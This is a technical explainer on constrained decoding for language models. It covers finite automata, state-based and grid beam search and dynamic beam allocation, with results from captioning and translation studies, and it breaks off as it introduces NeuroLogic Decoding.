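# Lexically and vocabulary-constrained decoding: how required and permitted words are enforced in generated text, and what that guarantees

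## How language models choose words, and what a word constraint is

Lexically constrained decoding methods make a language model's output contain particular words or phrases. Related methods, called vocabulary-constrained decoding, allow only words from a permitted list. Both leave the trained model unchanged and alter only decoding, the procedure that turns the model's predictions into text. Researchers in image captioning and machine translation developed the main search methods around 2016 and 2017, using the much older mathematical theory of finite automata.

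People use these methods when they already know some of the words a text must contain. A dialogue system that confirms a booking must give the right restaurant and time. Translators work from glossaries, and *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search* (Hokamp and Liu, 2017) applies a glossary of software terms to a general-purpose translation system trained on little text of that kind. *Guided Open Vocabulary Image Captioning with Constrained Beam Search* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) forces labels from an image tagger into captions, so that a model can write "zebra" even if its training captions did not contain the word. Publishers of graded reading texts for language learners have the opposite problem, because they must keep out any word that is not on a list of words the pupils know.

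### From probabilities to a text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for", after which "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Once "all" is in place the model computes a fresh set of probabilities, and now "the" gets 0.77. The probability of continuing with "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The same multiplication works at any length. For an output *y* of *T* tokens and an input *x* (a prompt, a sentence to translate, an image),

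$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x).$$

Programs add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves, because a product of hundreds of small numbers soon becomes too small to store. This doesn't change the ranking of outputs.

A decoding method uses these probabilities to choose the text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step and never revisits a choice, so it can miss a more probable sequence. In the toy example in Hugging Face's *How to generate text*, greedy decoding produces "The nice woman", with probability 0.2, although "The dog has" is more probable, at 0.36. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. This produces varied text but occasionally selects an odd token, which then becomes part of the context for every later token.

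Scoring every possible output would find the most probable one, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. For a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and a text of ten tokens, exhaustive search has to score 10⁴⁰ sequences, while greedy decoding needs only 10⁵ next-token scores (Dive into Deep Learning, *Beam Search*). An efficient algorithm that always finds the most probable output is unlikely to exist, because the problem is NP-hard in general (University of Notre Dame, *Natural Language Processing*, 2023).

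Beam search is the usual compromise. It keeps a fixed number *b* of partial outputs, called hypotheses, extends each of them with every possible next token, and retains the *b* most probable results for the next step. Greedy decoding is the case *b* = 1. A larger beam repairs many of greedy decoding's mistakes, though by no means all of them. Take an invented captioning model with three possible first tokens:

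| First token | Probability | Best second token | Probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | man | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| The | 0.3 | man | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Two | 0.2 | people | 0.9 | 0.18 |

With *b* = 2, the search keeps "A" and "The" after the first step and discards "Two". If no other continuation of "A" or "The" scores above 0.10, the beam then holds "A man" and "The man", and the search returns "A man" at 0.15. It misses the best two-token caption, "Two people" at 0.18, because it discarded "Two" before scoring its continuations. A beam of three would have found that caption, but with a real vocabulary we can't know in advance how wide the beam would have to be.

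*From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) collects evidence that very wide beams degrade translations by favouring short outputs, and that exact search for the most probable translation often returned an empty one. Narrow beams still work reasonably well for translation and similar tasks, but many commercial services offer only sampling. Constraint methods exist for both beam search and sampling.

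### A constraint is a set of acceptable strings

It is most useful to think of a constraint as the set of all acceptable strings. *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?* (Gârbacea and Mei, 2022) defines a constraint as a testable statement about the output, and a condition as a testable statement about the input. For example, "Translate this sentence" sets up a condition, while "the translation contains the word *Schraube*" is a constraint, which a program can check without interpreting the German.

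Four kinds of word constraint are common. The simplest is the required phrase, a run of one or more tokens that must appear in the output, unbroken and in order. Often the exact form of a word doesn't matter, so the second kind requires any one of several forms. For example, on CommonGen, a benchmark where the model must write a sentence using given concepts, "snow", "snowing" and "snowy" all count for the concept of snow. The third kind is the forbidden phrase, which must not appear anywhere in the output. The fourth, a permitted vocabulary, is stricter because it rules out every word except those on a list.

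A constraint of any of these kinds can be hard or soft. A hard constraint is one that the procedure never lets a returned output violate. Soft constraints only raise or lower scores, so a sufficiently determined probability can override them. Many services let users add a bonus or penalty to chosen tokens, and a moderate penalty of this sort is soft: the unwanted token becomes rarer and still turns up. In symbols, for a set *C* of acceptable strings, the hard version has the target

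$$p(y \mid x, C) \propto p(y \mid x)\cdot \mathbf{1}\{y \in C\},$$

where the last factor is 1 if *y* belongs to *C* and 0 otherwise. Unacceptable strings drop to zero and the rest keep their relative proportions. A search method looks for the most probable string under this distribution, and a sampling method tries to draw from it.

### Regular expressions and finite automata

The set *C* is usually infinite, or as good as infinite, so nobody can write it out. A regular expression describes such a set in a short pattern, built from single tokens by putting patterns one after another, by offering alternatives, and by repetition. Write Σ for the whole token vocabulary and let a star mean "any number of these, including none". Then $\Sigma^*$ matches any text at all, and "must contain the phrase *c*" becomes "anything, then *c*, then anything". If for the moment every word is a single token,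 the four kinds look like this:

| Constraint | Pattern |
|---|---|
| Required phrase *c* | $\Sigma^*\, c\; \Sigma^*$ |
| One of several forms | $\Sigma^* (c_1 \cup c_2 \cup c_3)\, \Sigma^*$ |
| Forbidden phrase *c* | every string except those in $\Sigma^*\, c\; \Sigma^*$ |
| Permitted vocabulary *W* | $W^*$ |

Mismatches between words and tokens cause the most trouble for constraints that allow only certain words, because a model can combine permitted tokens into a word that is not permitted.

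A program can enforce a pattern during decoding by representing it as a finite automaton, which it can follow one token at a time. An automaton has a finite set of states, including a start state and some accepting states, and a transition function that takes the current state and the next token and gives the new state. It accepts a string if reading the string from the start state ends in an accepting state. Koo, Liu and He (2024), in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, call the set of strings an automaton accepts its language, and cite Kleene's (1951) result that regular expressions and finite automata describe exactly the same sets. Finite automata can express every word constraint, but some other patterns, such as brackets nested to any depth, require a machine with a stack.

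*Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) gives a three-state automaton for the two-token phrase "gets cold". The automaton starts in state A, which means that no part of the phrase is in progress. State B means that the last token was "gets", and state C, the only accepting state, means that the phrase has appeared. From A, "gets" leads to B and every other token leads back to A. From B, "cold" leads to C. The automaton then stays in C whatever tokens follow, because the phrase has already appeared.

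When the text begins the phrase but doesn't finish it, the automaton falls back to the state for the longest beginning of the phrase that the text now ends with. In "it gets dark and gets cold", the first "gets" moves the automaton from A to B, "dark" sends it back to A, and the second "gets" starts a new match, which "cold" completes. If "gets" follows "gets", the automaton must stay in B, because the second "gets" may itself begin the phrase. Longer phrases have more such cases. If the phrase is "as soon as possible" and the text so far ends in "as soon as", the next token "soon" breaks the three-token match, but the text now ends in "as soon", so the automaton moves to the state for two matched tokens rather than to the start. The Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, a string-matching method from 1977, computes all these fallbacks in advance, and a phrase of *n* tokens needs only *n* + 1 states.

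The related Aho–Corasick algorithm handles several alternative forms in a single automaton. An automaton that requires a phrase can also forbid it if its accepting and non-accepting states are swapped. These constructions also apply outside language. *Flexible RNA design under structure and sequence constraints using formal languages* (2013) uses them to require some motifs in a designed molecule and exclude others.

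The exchange of states works only if the automaton is deterministic, meaning that each combination of state and token leads to exactly one next state. A nondeterministic automaton may offer several next states, and accepts a string if any path through it ends in an accepting state. Every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent, which can be far larger. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) report that, for a grammar of database queries written in characters, the nondeterministic automaton had 7,999 states and the deterministic one had 57,263. With tokens instead of characters, the nondeterministic automaton had 31,858 states, and the computer ran out of memory before it finished building the deterministic one. An automaton that requires only a few words is much smaller, though one that requires many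 may not be.

### Several requirements at once

Most applications impose more than one requirement, so a string must belong to the set of strings that each requirement allows. The intersection of two automata is an automaton that accepts exactly the strings that both accept. Each of its states is a pair, with one state from each original automaton. Each token updates both states in the pair, and the pair is accepting when both of its states are.

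Anderson and colleagues use the example of a caption that must contain "chair" or "chairs", and also "desk" or "table". Each requirement alone needs two states, "not yet met" and "met". Their intersection has four states: neither met, only the first met, only the second met, and both met. Allowing "chairs" as well as "chair" adds no states, because both tokens trigger the same transition. But each further requirement doubles the number of states, so ten single-word requirements need 1,024.

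The automaton can also track where the text ends. *TRIDENT* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that requires both "cat" and "politician" before the special token that ends the text. Its automaton adds two states to the four just described: an accepting state, reached by ending the text after both words, and a dead state, reached by ending it earlier, from which no continuation leads to acceptance. In this example "politician" takes three tokens, "cat" one and the end marker one, so the start state is at least five tokens from acceptance. The decoder can use this distance to detect when too few tokens remain.

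### Why the obvious procedures fail

Decoding as usual and then discarding outputs that fail the constraint can leave no output at all, even when a highly probable one would pass. In the captioning example above, suppose the caption must contain "people". A beam of two finishes with "A man" and "The man", and the filter rejects both, although the most probable caption contains "people". Anderson and colleagues object to filtering because, if only rather improbable outputs satisfy the constraint, the beam may have to be infeasibly large for one of them to survive. Wide beams also tend to favour short outputs, which are less likely to contain a required word.

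Filtering samples, known as rejection sampling, has the same problem. If one output in a thousand contains a required name, the procedure needs a thousand draws on average; with two such names that occur independently, it needs a million. Dang and colleagues use it as their standard of correctness because the samples that pass follow the target distribution exactly, but they consider it impractical for demanding constraints. Welleck and colleagues add that it is not guaranteed to stop. It works well when most outputs already satisfy the constraint.

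The second idea is to apply the test earlier, to every partial output. This is sound for forbidden phrases and permitted vocabularies, because no continuation can remove a violation once it has appeared. The decoder can apply a token mask, a list of the tokens allowed at the next step, and give all others probability zero. The same test fails for required words, because almost every acceptable text starts without them. If a caption must contain "people", a test after the first token would reject "A", "The" and "Two" and accept only "people". With two required words, it would reject every first token.

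Blocking the end marker until every required word has appeared is also not enough. It stops the decoder from returning an output that lacks a required word, but a single beam ranks all hypotheses together by probability. A hypothesis that has just added an unlikely required word tends to rank below others that haven't added it yet, so the beam can fill up with fluent sentences that never include the word. Anderson and colleagues therefore give each state of the automaton its own beam. The state records progress toward the requirements, so each hypothesis is compared with others that have made the same progress.

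## Forcing required words by tracking every combination already used

Anderson and colleagues used a separate beam for each automaton state and called the method constrained beam search. Others call it DFA-constrained beam search, after the deterministic finite automaton that guides it. State-based beam search is a plainer name for it.

### The search step by step

At the start, the beam of the start state holds the empty text and all other beams are empty. At each step the search extends every hypothesis in every beam by every possible token. The automaton's transition function δ gives the state that each extended hypothesis has reached, and the hypothesis becomes a candidate for that state's beam. If $B_{t-1}^{s'}$ is the beam of state *s′* after the previous step, the candidates for state *s* at step *t* are

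$$E_t^{s} = \bigcup_{s'} \{(y, w) : y \in B_{t-1}^{s'},\; w \in \Sigma,\; \delta(s', w) = s\}.$$

The new beam for *s* is the *b* most probable members of this set. Each state has its own *b* places, so no hypothesis can lose its place to one in a different state.

In the earlier example, a caption must contain "chair" or "chairs", and also "desk" or "table". The example's four states become beams 0 to 3, and beam 3 belongs to the accepting state. The invented model below writes short labels for pictures of furniture. To keep the arithmetic small, each beam has one place (*b* = 1).

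| Text so far | Probabilities of the next token |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | office 0.70, desk 0.12, chair 0.10, table 0.05, chairs 0.03 |
| office | chair 0.40, desk 0.25, lamp 0.15, chairs 0.10, end 0.10 |
| desk | chair 0.50, lamp 0.20, end 0.20, chairs 0.10 |
| chair | end 0.80, desk 0.10, lamp 0.10 |
| office lamp | end 0.90, and 0.10 |
| office chair | end 0.85, and 0.15 |
| office desk | end 0.80, chair 0.12, lamp 0.08 |
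| desk chair | end 0.90, and 0.10 |

The four beams then develop as follows:

| Beam | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: neither | office, 0.70 | office lamp, 0.105 | office lamp and, 0.0105 |
| 1: chair only | chair, 0.10 | office chair, 0.28 | office chair and, 0.042 |
| 2: desk or table only | desk, 0.12 | office desk, 0.175 | office desk lamp, 0.014 |
| 3: both | empty | desk chair, 0.06 | desk chair (finished), 0.054 |

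In step 1, "desk" and "table" both lead to beam 2, which has only one place. "Desk" fills it because it is more probable. Beam 3 stays empty because a single token can't meet both requirements.

In step 2, "office chair" moves from beam 0 to beam 1 with probability 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28. It displaces the continuations of "chair", the most probable of which has 0.08. "Desk chair" moves from beam 2 to beam 3 with probability 0.06. An ordinary beam with four places would have dropped it, because six other candidates are more probable. Here it competes only with "desk chairs" (0.012) and "chair desk" (0.01).

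In step 3, the search adds the end marker to "desk chair", which finishes with a score of 0.054. It also produces the finished text "office chair", which scores 0.238, but discards it because it contains neither "desk" nor "table" and neither word can be added after the end marker. Without the constraint, "office chair" would have been the better answer, with a score more than four times as high.

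Beam 3 was certain to receive a hypothesis because, as long as the model gives each required word some probability, every unfinished hypothesis can be extended to meet one more requirement. With *m* single-token requirements, the accepting beam therefore contains a hypothesis after *m* steps. That hypothesis may be very improbable, but later steps allow better candidates to reach the beam.

### When the search can stop

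The search stops when a finished hypothesis in an accepting state is more probable than every unfinished hypothesis in any beam. In the example this happens after step 3, when the finished hypothesis has probability 0.054 and the best unfinished one, "office chair and", has 0.042. If "office chair and" had 0.07, the search would have to continue, because "office chair and desk" might still finish above 0.054.

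Huang, Zhao and Ma (2018) prove in *When to Finish?* that the corresponding rule for ordinary beam search is safe. Each further token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one, so an unfinished text that is already less probable than the best finished one will remain so. The same argument covers any number of beams. But the result is optimal only "modulo beam size", that is, among the continuations of hypotheses that the search kept. In the example, beam 1 dropped "office chairs" (0.07) in step 2, and the proof does not rule out an acceptable continuation of it with a probability above 0.054.

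The proof also fails when a system divides the score by the text's length, a common remedy for the preference for short outputs, because a longer text can then score higher than a finished one. *Neural Machine Translation Decoding with Terminology Constraints* (Hasler, de Gispert and colleagues, 2018) combines state-based search with this kind of length normalisation, so the simple stopping rule would not be safe there. Huang and colleagues suggest rewarding each token up to an estimated ideal length, which restores a provable stopping point.

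### Why each requirement doubles the number of beams

Each single-word requirement doubles the number of states, so the intersection for *m* of them has 2^*m* states, one for each subset of the requirements.

Any automaton that enforces the required words needs at least one state for each combination of them already used. If two partial texts have used different combinations, one of them contains a required word, such as "desk", that the other lacks. When both texts are continued with only the required words that the first still lacks, the first becomes acceptable, but the second still has no "desk". An automaton that was in the same state after both partial texts would have to accept both continued texts or reject both. *On the state complexity of closures and interiors of regular languages* (2014) uses such pairs to prove the lower bound for texts in which every letter of an alphabet must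 appear. The argument also holds for nondeterministic automata.

Alternative forms of a word share a transition, so Anderson and colleagues could use WordNet, a lexical database, to expand each required word to all the vocabulary words that share its dictionary form, without adding beams. This works only when each alternative is a single token. Hasler and colleagues point out that a longer alternative needs its own intermediate states, and current language models split many inflected forms into several tokens. In *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy*, Papay and Klinger (2026) left state-based search out of their CommonGen experiment because multi-token forms made the automata much larger.

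Required phrases add states for partial progress. Consider *m* phrases that have no tokens in common, with lengths *n*₁ to *n*ₘ. A text can be in the middle of only one of them at a time. A phrase of *nᵢ* tokens has *nᵢ* − 1 intermediate positions, and the automaton needs a copy of each for every subset of the other requirements, of which there are 2^(*m*−1). The total is

$$2^{m} + 2^{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(n_i - 1).$$

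With three requirements, a two-token phrase thus adds four states to the basic eight, and a three-token phrase adds eight. *nocaps* (Agrawal, Desai and colleagues, 2018) counts states the same way and uses 24, enough for one single-word object name and two three-word names. Papay and Klinger give *l* × 2^*k* as the worst case for *k* phrases of *l* tokens. This matches the formula when there are two phrases but is too low for three or more, because the automaton must also record which phrase is in progress.

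The automaton of Hasler and colleagues is stricter than these. Once a phrase has begun, it allows only the phrase's next token. It therefore needs no fallback transitions, but it excludes some good texts. If the required phrase is "gets cold", for example, it cannot produce "it gets dark and gets cold".

A looser requirement can make the automaton smaller. *Partially-Supervised Image Captioning* (Anderson, Gould and Johnson, 2018) requires each caption to mention any two of three labels, since labels such as "bike" and "bicycle" may be redundant. Its automaton has eight states, but the four accepting states could be merged into one, leaving five.

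At every step, the model scores the continuations of up to *b* hypotheses per state. With a beam size of five, that means up to 80 hypotheses for four requirements and 5,120 for ten. Anderson and colleagues found that four requirements were enough for captions, but *Story Realization* (2019), which used the search to turn plot events into sentences, describes difficulties with only five required tokens.

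State-based search takes more computation, but it finds more probable texts. Papay and Klinger asked a small language model for one-sentence stories that had to include five random common words, a task that needs 32 states. Over 1,000 sets of words, the average negative log-probability of the story was 58.4 with state-based search and 60.8 with a less computationally demanding search that groups hypotheses by the number of required tokens still to come. The state-based stories were therefore about eleven times as probable on (geometric) average. Part of this advantage comes from keeping many more hypotheses.

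### Captions for objects missing from the training data

Anderson and colleagues tested the search on objects missing from a captioning model's training captions. They used MSCOCO, a set of photographs with five human captions each, and followed an existing design that removes every training image whose captions mention a bottle, bus, couch, microwave, pizza, racket, suitcase or zebra. This cut the training set from 82,783 images to 70,194. They also used a separate image tagger, unchanged from an earlier system, that had learned from the full set which words go with which images. The search then forced the tagger's one to four most confident tags into each caption, with a beam size of five.

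Forcing "zebra" requires a model that can give "zebra" a probability. The captioning model represents every word by a fixed list of numbers, computed from a large body of ordinary text so that similar words have similar lists. It outputs a list of the same length and gives higher probability to words whose lists match that output more closely. A new word can therefore be added to the vocabulary by adding its list, and the model treats "zebra" much as it treats similar words already in its vocabulary. Current language models don't need this device because they can spell out an unfamiliar word from smaller tokens, though the word then counts as a phrase and adds states.

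Two measures matter most in the results. F1 combines precision and recall for mentions of the eight excluded objects, with a maximum of 100. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches the human reference captions, giving more weight to distinctive words.

| Required tags | F1 for excluded objects | CIDEr, images with excluded objects | CIDEr, other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.7 | 93.0 |
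| 1 predicted | 27.2 | 68.9 | 93.4 |
| 2 predicted | 38.7 | 75.4 | 92.8 |
| 3 predicted | 48.4 | 77.5 | 90.4 |
| 4 predicted | 54.0 | 77.9 | 86.3 |
| 3 from the reference captions | 54.5 | 119.6 | 135.5 |
| None, model trained on all captions | 59.4 | 93.8 | 91.7 |

Requiring four predicted tags in each caption raises F1 from 0 to 54.0. The earlier system that supplied the tagger built the same predictions into its model during training and scored 39.8. Every caption contains all its required tags, but the score is still well below 100 because the tagger often misses the object or lists one that no human caption mentions. F1 for individual objects ranges from 16.3 for bottles to 85.7 for zebras.

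Adding constraints eventually lowered CIDEr on images of familiar objects, from 93.0 without tags to 86.3 with four. Most of the loss came with the fourth tag, which lowered the score by 4.1 points there and raised it by only 0.4 on the images with excluded objects. The share of captions identical to the unconstrained ones fell from 36% with two tags to 3% with four. However, SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relations in a caption with those in the references, rose slightly on familiar images, from 17.6 to 18.0.

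### How much depends on the right words

The row with tags from the reference captions is an oracle test, which gives the search information no real system would have. For each test image, the required words were the three that appeared most often in its human captions, excluding function words. The model and search stayed the same, but CIDEr on images with excluded objects rose from 77.5 with three predicted tags to 119.6, well above the 93.8 of a model trained on all the captions.

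This shows how strongly the result depends on the choice of required words, but it exaggerates the benefit. CIDEr measures agreement with the same captions that supplied the tags, so part of the gain is automatic. F1 barely changed, because an object can appear in an image without being among the three most frequent words in its captions.

The nocaps benchmark, a fairer test, has 15,100 images and nearly 400 kinds of object that are rare or absent in the MSCOCO captions. Agrawal and colleagues passed up to three detected objects to the search and returned the most probable caption that contained at least two of them. On the validation images, CIDEr rose from 55.3 to 73.1, and to 74.3 with better word representations. Replacing the detector's output with the correct object labels raised it to 83.3, close to the 87.1 of human captions. These labels came from a separate annotation of the images,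 but they are not wholly independent of the reference captions because the caption writers were shown them as optional keywords.

The detector could also report correct labels, such as "human eye" or "mammal", that may not belong in the caption. Agrawal and colleagues removed 39 such classes and resolved overlapping detections. Without these filters, the score dropped from 74.3 to 69.6. (Their main text puts the loss at about 8 points, but the detailed scores give 4.7.) Applying word constraints to every image can also lower scores on images that don't need them. On ordinary MSCOCO images, whose objects the model could already describe, the search lowered CIDEr from 116.2 to 97.7.

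Anderson and colleagues had suggested, with some surprise, that tags may help more during decoding than during training. The results of the 2018 study, by three of the same four authors, suggest the opposite. It used state-based search to complete captions for images that had only labels, then trained the model on those captions. With unconstrained beam search, the retrained model reached an F1 of 63.4, against 26.9 for a model that used the labels only as constraints during decoding. Adding constraints to the retrained model did not improve its score (62.4). The constraints required only two of three labels, and a stricter rule would have narrowed the gap. Even so, knowledge that is available in advance is better used in training. Constraints during decoding remain useful for words that become known only when the text is needed, such as the name in a booking.

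### What human judges preferred

Anderson and colleagues also asked people to compare captions for 5,000 images from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 object categories. Each caption the search produced had to include a correct name for the image's category. If a category had several names, they ran the search once per name and kept the most probable caption. Three judges compared each result with a caption a person had written for the same image.

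Judges rated the constrained caption better than the human one in 12% of comparisons and equally good in 10%, for a total of 22%. The total for the unconstrained model was 11%, on a smaller sample of 1,000 images. The best system in the MSCOCO captioning challenge had reached 28% under the same protocol, but on images like those in its training data. When judges compared constrained and unconstrained captions directly, they preferred the constrained one 39% of the time and the unconstrained one 13%. Most of the remaining comparisons were ties between two poor captions, and some constrained captions made no sense.

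Captioning models have since overtaken these results without word constraints. In *ToVE*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) report a CIDEr of 110.2 on nocaps for a model not trained on that benchmark. Human captions score 87.1, but a higher score does not by itself mean better captions, since the unconstrained model of 2018 also beat human captions on MSCOCO, by 116.2 to 85.4. Human votes are better evidence, and in *CapArena*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) collected more than 6,000 pairwise judgements of long, detailed descriptions. They found that those by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, matched or beat careful human ones.

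## Cheaper searches that track only how many required words are used

State-based search takes a lot of computation because it keeps a separate beam for every combination of required words. Grid beam search, which Hokamp and Liu developed for machine translation, groups hypotheses by how many required tokens they have used, not by which ones. Ten single-token requirements have 1,024 combinations but only eleven possible counts, from zero to ten, so eleven beams are enough. However, hypotheses that have used different required words must compete for places in the same beam if their counts match.

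### A grid of steps and counts

The beams form a grid, with a column for each step *t* and a row for each number *c* of required tokens covered so far. A required phrase of three tokens accounts for three rows, and a required word of one token counts as a phrase of length one. The search fills the grid column by column. A hypothesis can enter the beam at (*t*, *c*) through any of these operations:

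| Operation | Extends a hypothesis from | Adds |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | (*t* − 1, *c*) | one of the model's most probable next tokens |
| Start | (*t* − 1, *c* − 1) | the first token of a required phrase not yet used |
| Continue | (*t* − 1, *c* − 1) | the next token of a phrase already begun |

Hokamp and Liu call a hypothesis closed while it is in the middle of a phrase, when the search can only continue that phrase. Otherwise it is open, and the search can extend it by generating freely or starting a new phrase. The search records which phrases each hypothesis has covered, so that it doesn't count the same one twice. Each beam keeps its *b* most probable candidates. The search returns the most probable text that has reached the top row and then ended.

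The furniture labels in the earlier example must contain "chair" or "chairs" and also "desk" or "table". A grid search merges the beam for labels that meet only the first requirement with the beam for labels that meet only the second. If each beam holds one candidate, the merged beam keeps "desk" (0.12) and drops "chair" (0.10) after the first step. After the second step, it keeps "office chair" (0.28) and drops "office desk" (0.175). The search still returns "desk chair" (0.054), using three beams instead of four. If the best label had begun with "chair", the search would have missed it.

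A closed hypothesis must continue its phrase, but a search that requires "gets cold" can still produce "it gets dark and gets cold". The first "gets" enters the grid twice, once as an ordinary generated word and once as the start of the phrase, and the ordinary copy can continue with "dark". Papay and Klinger note that these duplicates may take places from other hypotheses, though they don't expect this to matter much in practice. For a phrase with a gap, such as "ask someone out", Hokamp and Liu suggest treating "ask" and "out" as separate requirements and blocking "out" until "ask" and at least one other token have appeared.

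At each step the search fills only part of the column. If *C* is the total number of required tokens and *T* the maximum length, the loop runs over

$$\max(0,\; C + t - T) \;\le\; c \;\le\; \min(t,\, C).$$

The upper limit holds because a text of *t* tokens can't contain more than *t* required ones. The lower limit drops hypotheses that have too few steps left to fit their remaining required tokens. With six required tokens and a maximum length of 20, a hypothesis has four steps left after step 16, so it must already have covered at least two. The lower limit doesn't reserve a step for the end marker, so a text can include every required word and still have no room for the marker.

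### Dividing one beam instead of adding more

Grid beam search keeps *b*(*C* + 1) hypotheses, a number that changes from sentence to sentence. Post and Vilar (2018), in *Fast Lexically Constrained Decoding with Dynamic Beam Allocation for Neural Machine Translation*, call this impractical because most translation software fixes the beam size when it loads the model, and a variable beam makes it harder to process several sentences together. Their alternative, dynamic beam allocation, keeps a single beam of fixed size *k* and divides it among "banks", the groups of hypotheses that would have separate beams in a grid search.

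Like ordinary beam search, dynamic allocation considers the *k* most probable extensions overall, but it adds two more sources of candidates. It extends every hypothesis in the beam with each required token that the hypothesis still lacks, so that some candidates always add a required token. It also extends every hypothesis with its own most probable next token. Otherwise, the search might never consider the natural continuation of a text that has just gained an improbable word.

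The search sorts the candidates into *C* + 1 banks by the number of required tokens they have covered. Each bank receives an equal share of the beam, rounded down, and any remainder goes to the bank for hypotheses that have covered everything. (Post and Vilar print the share as ⌊*k*/*C*⌋, but it has to be ⌊*k*/(*C* + 1)⌋, or the shares could add up to more than the beam.)

Equal shares would waste many places, since a text cannot cover four required tokens in one step. When a bank has more places than candidates, the spare places go to the nearest bank with candidates left over, then to the next nearest, until no spare places remain. In Post and Vilar's example, with a beam of five and four required tokens, all eight candidates have covered either none or one of the required tokens, so the places of the three empty banks go to the other two.

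Dynamic allocation also handles broken phrases differently. If a hypothesis has produced "gets" from the required phrase "gets cold" and the next token is "dark", the search "unwinds" the phrase by marking "gets" as not yet covered and moving the hypothesis back to a lower bank. A plain reset discards partial matches that an automaton's fallback transitions would keep. After "as soon as soon", for example, the text still ends in the first two tokens of "as soon as possible", but a reset sets the progress to zero. The phrase could then be completed without being counted, and the search would require it a second time.

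For ten single-token requirements and a beam size of five, the three methods keep very different numbers of hypotheses:

| Method | Groups | Hypotheses kept at each step |
|---|---|---|
| State-based search | 1,024 beams | 5,120 |
| Grid beam search | 11 beams | 55 |
| Dynamic beam allocation | 11 banks in one beam | 5 |

### What a small beam costs

Five places can't cover eleven banks. If a program follows the allocation rule exactly, the equal share rounds down to zero, so all five places go first to the bank for complete hypotheses. That bank is empty at the start, so the places pass to the nearest bank with candidates, which is the one with the most required tokens covered so far. After one step the beam would hold five texts that each consist of a required word, and after two steps it would hold five pairs of required words. The search would string all ten words together before it wrote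 anything else.

Post and Vilar measured the loss of quality on 2,737 English sentences and their German translations. They picked words at random from each human reference translation and required the system to use them. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores the output from 0 to 100 based on the runs of up to four words it shares with the reference. The score was 22.3 without constraints. Requiring three words per sentence raised it to 23.5 with a beam of five and to 26.7 with a beam of ten. The required words were the same in both cases, so most of the gain was lost by using the smaller beam.

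These three words came to 4.09 tokens on average, and to more than ten in some sentences, because the model splits many German words into pieces. A second set of runs, all with a beam of ten, shows what happens as the number of words grows:

| Required from the reference | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.5 |
| One random word | 25.5 |
| Two random words | 26.7 |
| Three random words | 26.9 |
| Four random words | 26.0 |
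| One four-word phrase | 35.0 |

Adding a fourth word lowered the score, even though that word also came from the reference. With a beam of five, four random words gave worse translations than no constraint, which happened in no other case at the usual settings. The four-word phrase did not have this problem at any beam size, though it averaged about as many tokens (5.45, against 5.43 for four separate words). Some of the phrase's large gain is automatic, because BLEU counts four-word matches. But a phrase also fixes the order of its words, whereas four separate words can appear in 24 orders, and a small beam can follow only a few of them.

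Pruning can do similar damage. Post and Vilar's decoder drops any hypothesis whose log-probability is too far below that of the best finished one. The permitted gap was 20 in the runs above. With a gap of 3, a value from earlier work on translation, output required to include four random words scored only 23.7.

### Where the required words end up

BLEU can rise just because the required words are present, wherever they appear in the sentence. Hokamp and Liu tested for this on sentences from the software company Autodesk, using an automatically extracted glossary. They compared grid beam search with two crude methods, one that inserts the same terms at random positions in the finished translation and one that puts them all at the beginning.

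| BLEU for translation from English into | German | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| No glossary | 26.17 | 32.45 | 15.41 |
| Terms at random positions | 25.18 | 31.48 | 18.26 |
| Terms at the beginning | 26.44 | 34.51 | 20.43 |
| Grid beam search | 27.99 | 35.05 | 29.15 |

Grid search did best in all three languages. In French, simply putting the terms at the beginning of the sentence achieved about four fifths of grid search's gain. In Portuguese, doing so achieved little more than a third, so most of the improvement there came from how the search used the terms.

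Post and Vilar measured where each required word or phrase began, as a percentage of the sentence's length, in both the reference and the system's output. The two positions had a correlation of 0.82. The decoder had no information about which source word a required word translated, so the translation model itself must have guided the placement. However, the required words came from a human translation of the same sentence, so each had a natural place in it.

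Forcing words from the reference also led to what Post and Vilar call reference aversion. Even one such word lowered the model's score for its own translation (the log-probability divided by length), and each further word lowered it more, while BLEU rose. Some loss is unavoidable, since the best translation that contains a given word can't score higher than the best translation overall. But translation systems assume that higher-scoring texts are better, and that assumption failed here. The same mismatch appears when very wide beams make translations worse.

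The gains depend on someone knowing the right words. Hokamp and Liu simulated a translator who corrects the system by supplying up to three missing words from the reference translation at a time. Three rounds of corrections raised BLEU for German from 18.4 to 43.9. Post and Vilar tried choosing the words automatically from a table of phrase translations and from a dictionary of names they extracted from film subtitles, but neither helped. Even a correct dictionary entry may have the wrong ending for its sentence, so that it doesn't agree grammatically with the words around it. *End-to-End Lexically Constrained Machine Translation for Morphologically Rich Languages* (2021) lists this as a drawback of constrained decoding in general.

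### Combining required and forbidden words

One remedy for wrong endings is to accept any form of a word. Lu, West and colleagues (2020), in *NeuroLogic Decoding*, go further and accept any logical combination of required and forbidden phrases. The user writes the constraint as a list of clauses, all of which should hold, and each clause offers one or more ways to satisfy it. A recipe might have the constraint

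$$(\text{beef} \lor \text{steak}) \land \text{garlic} \land \neg\,\text{pork},$$

which asks for beef or steak, and for garlic, and for no pork. Any combination of "and", "or" and "not" can be rewritten in this form.

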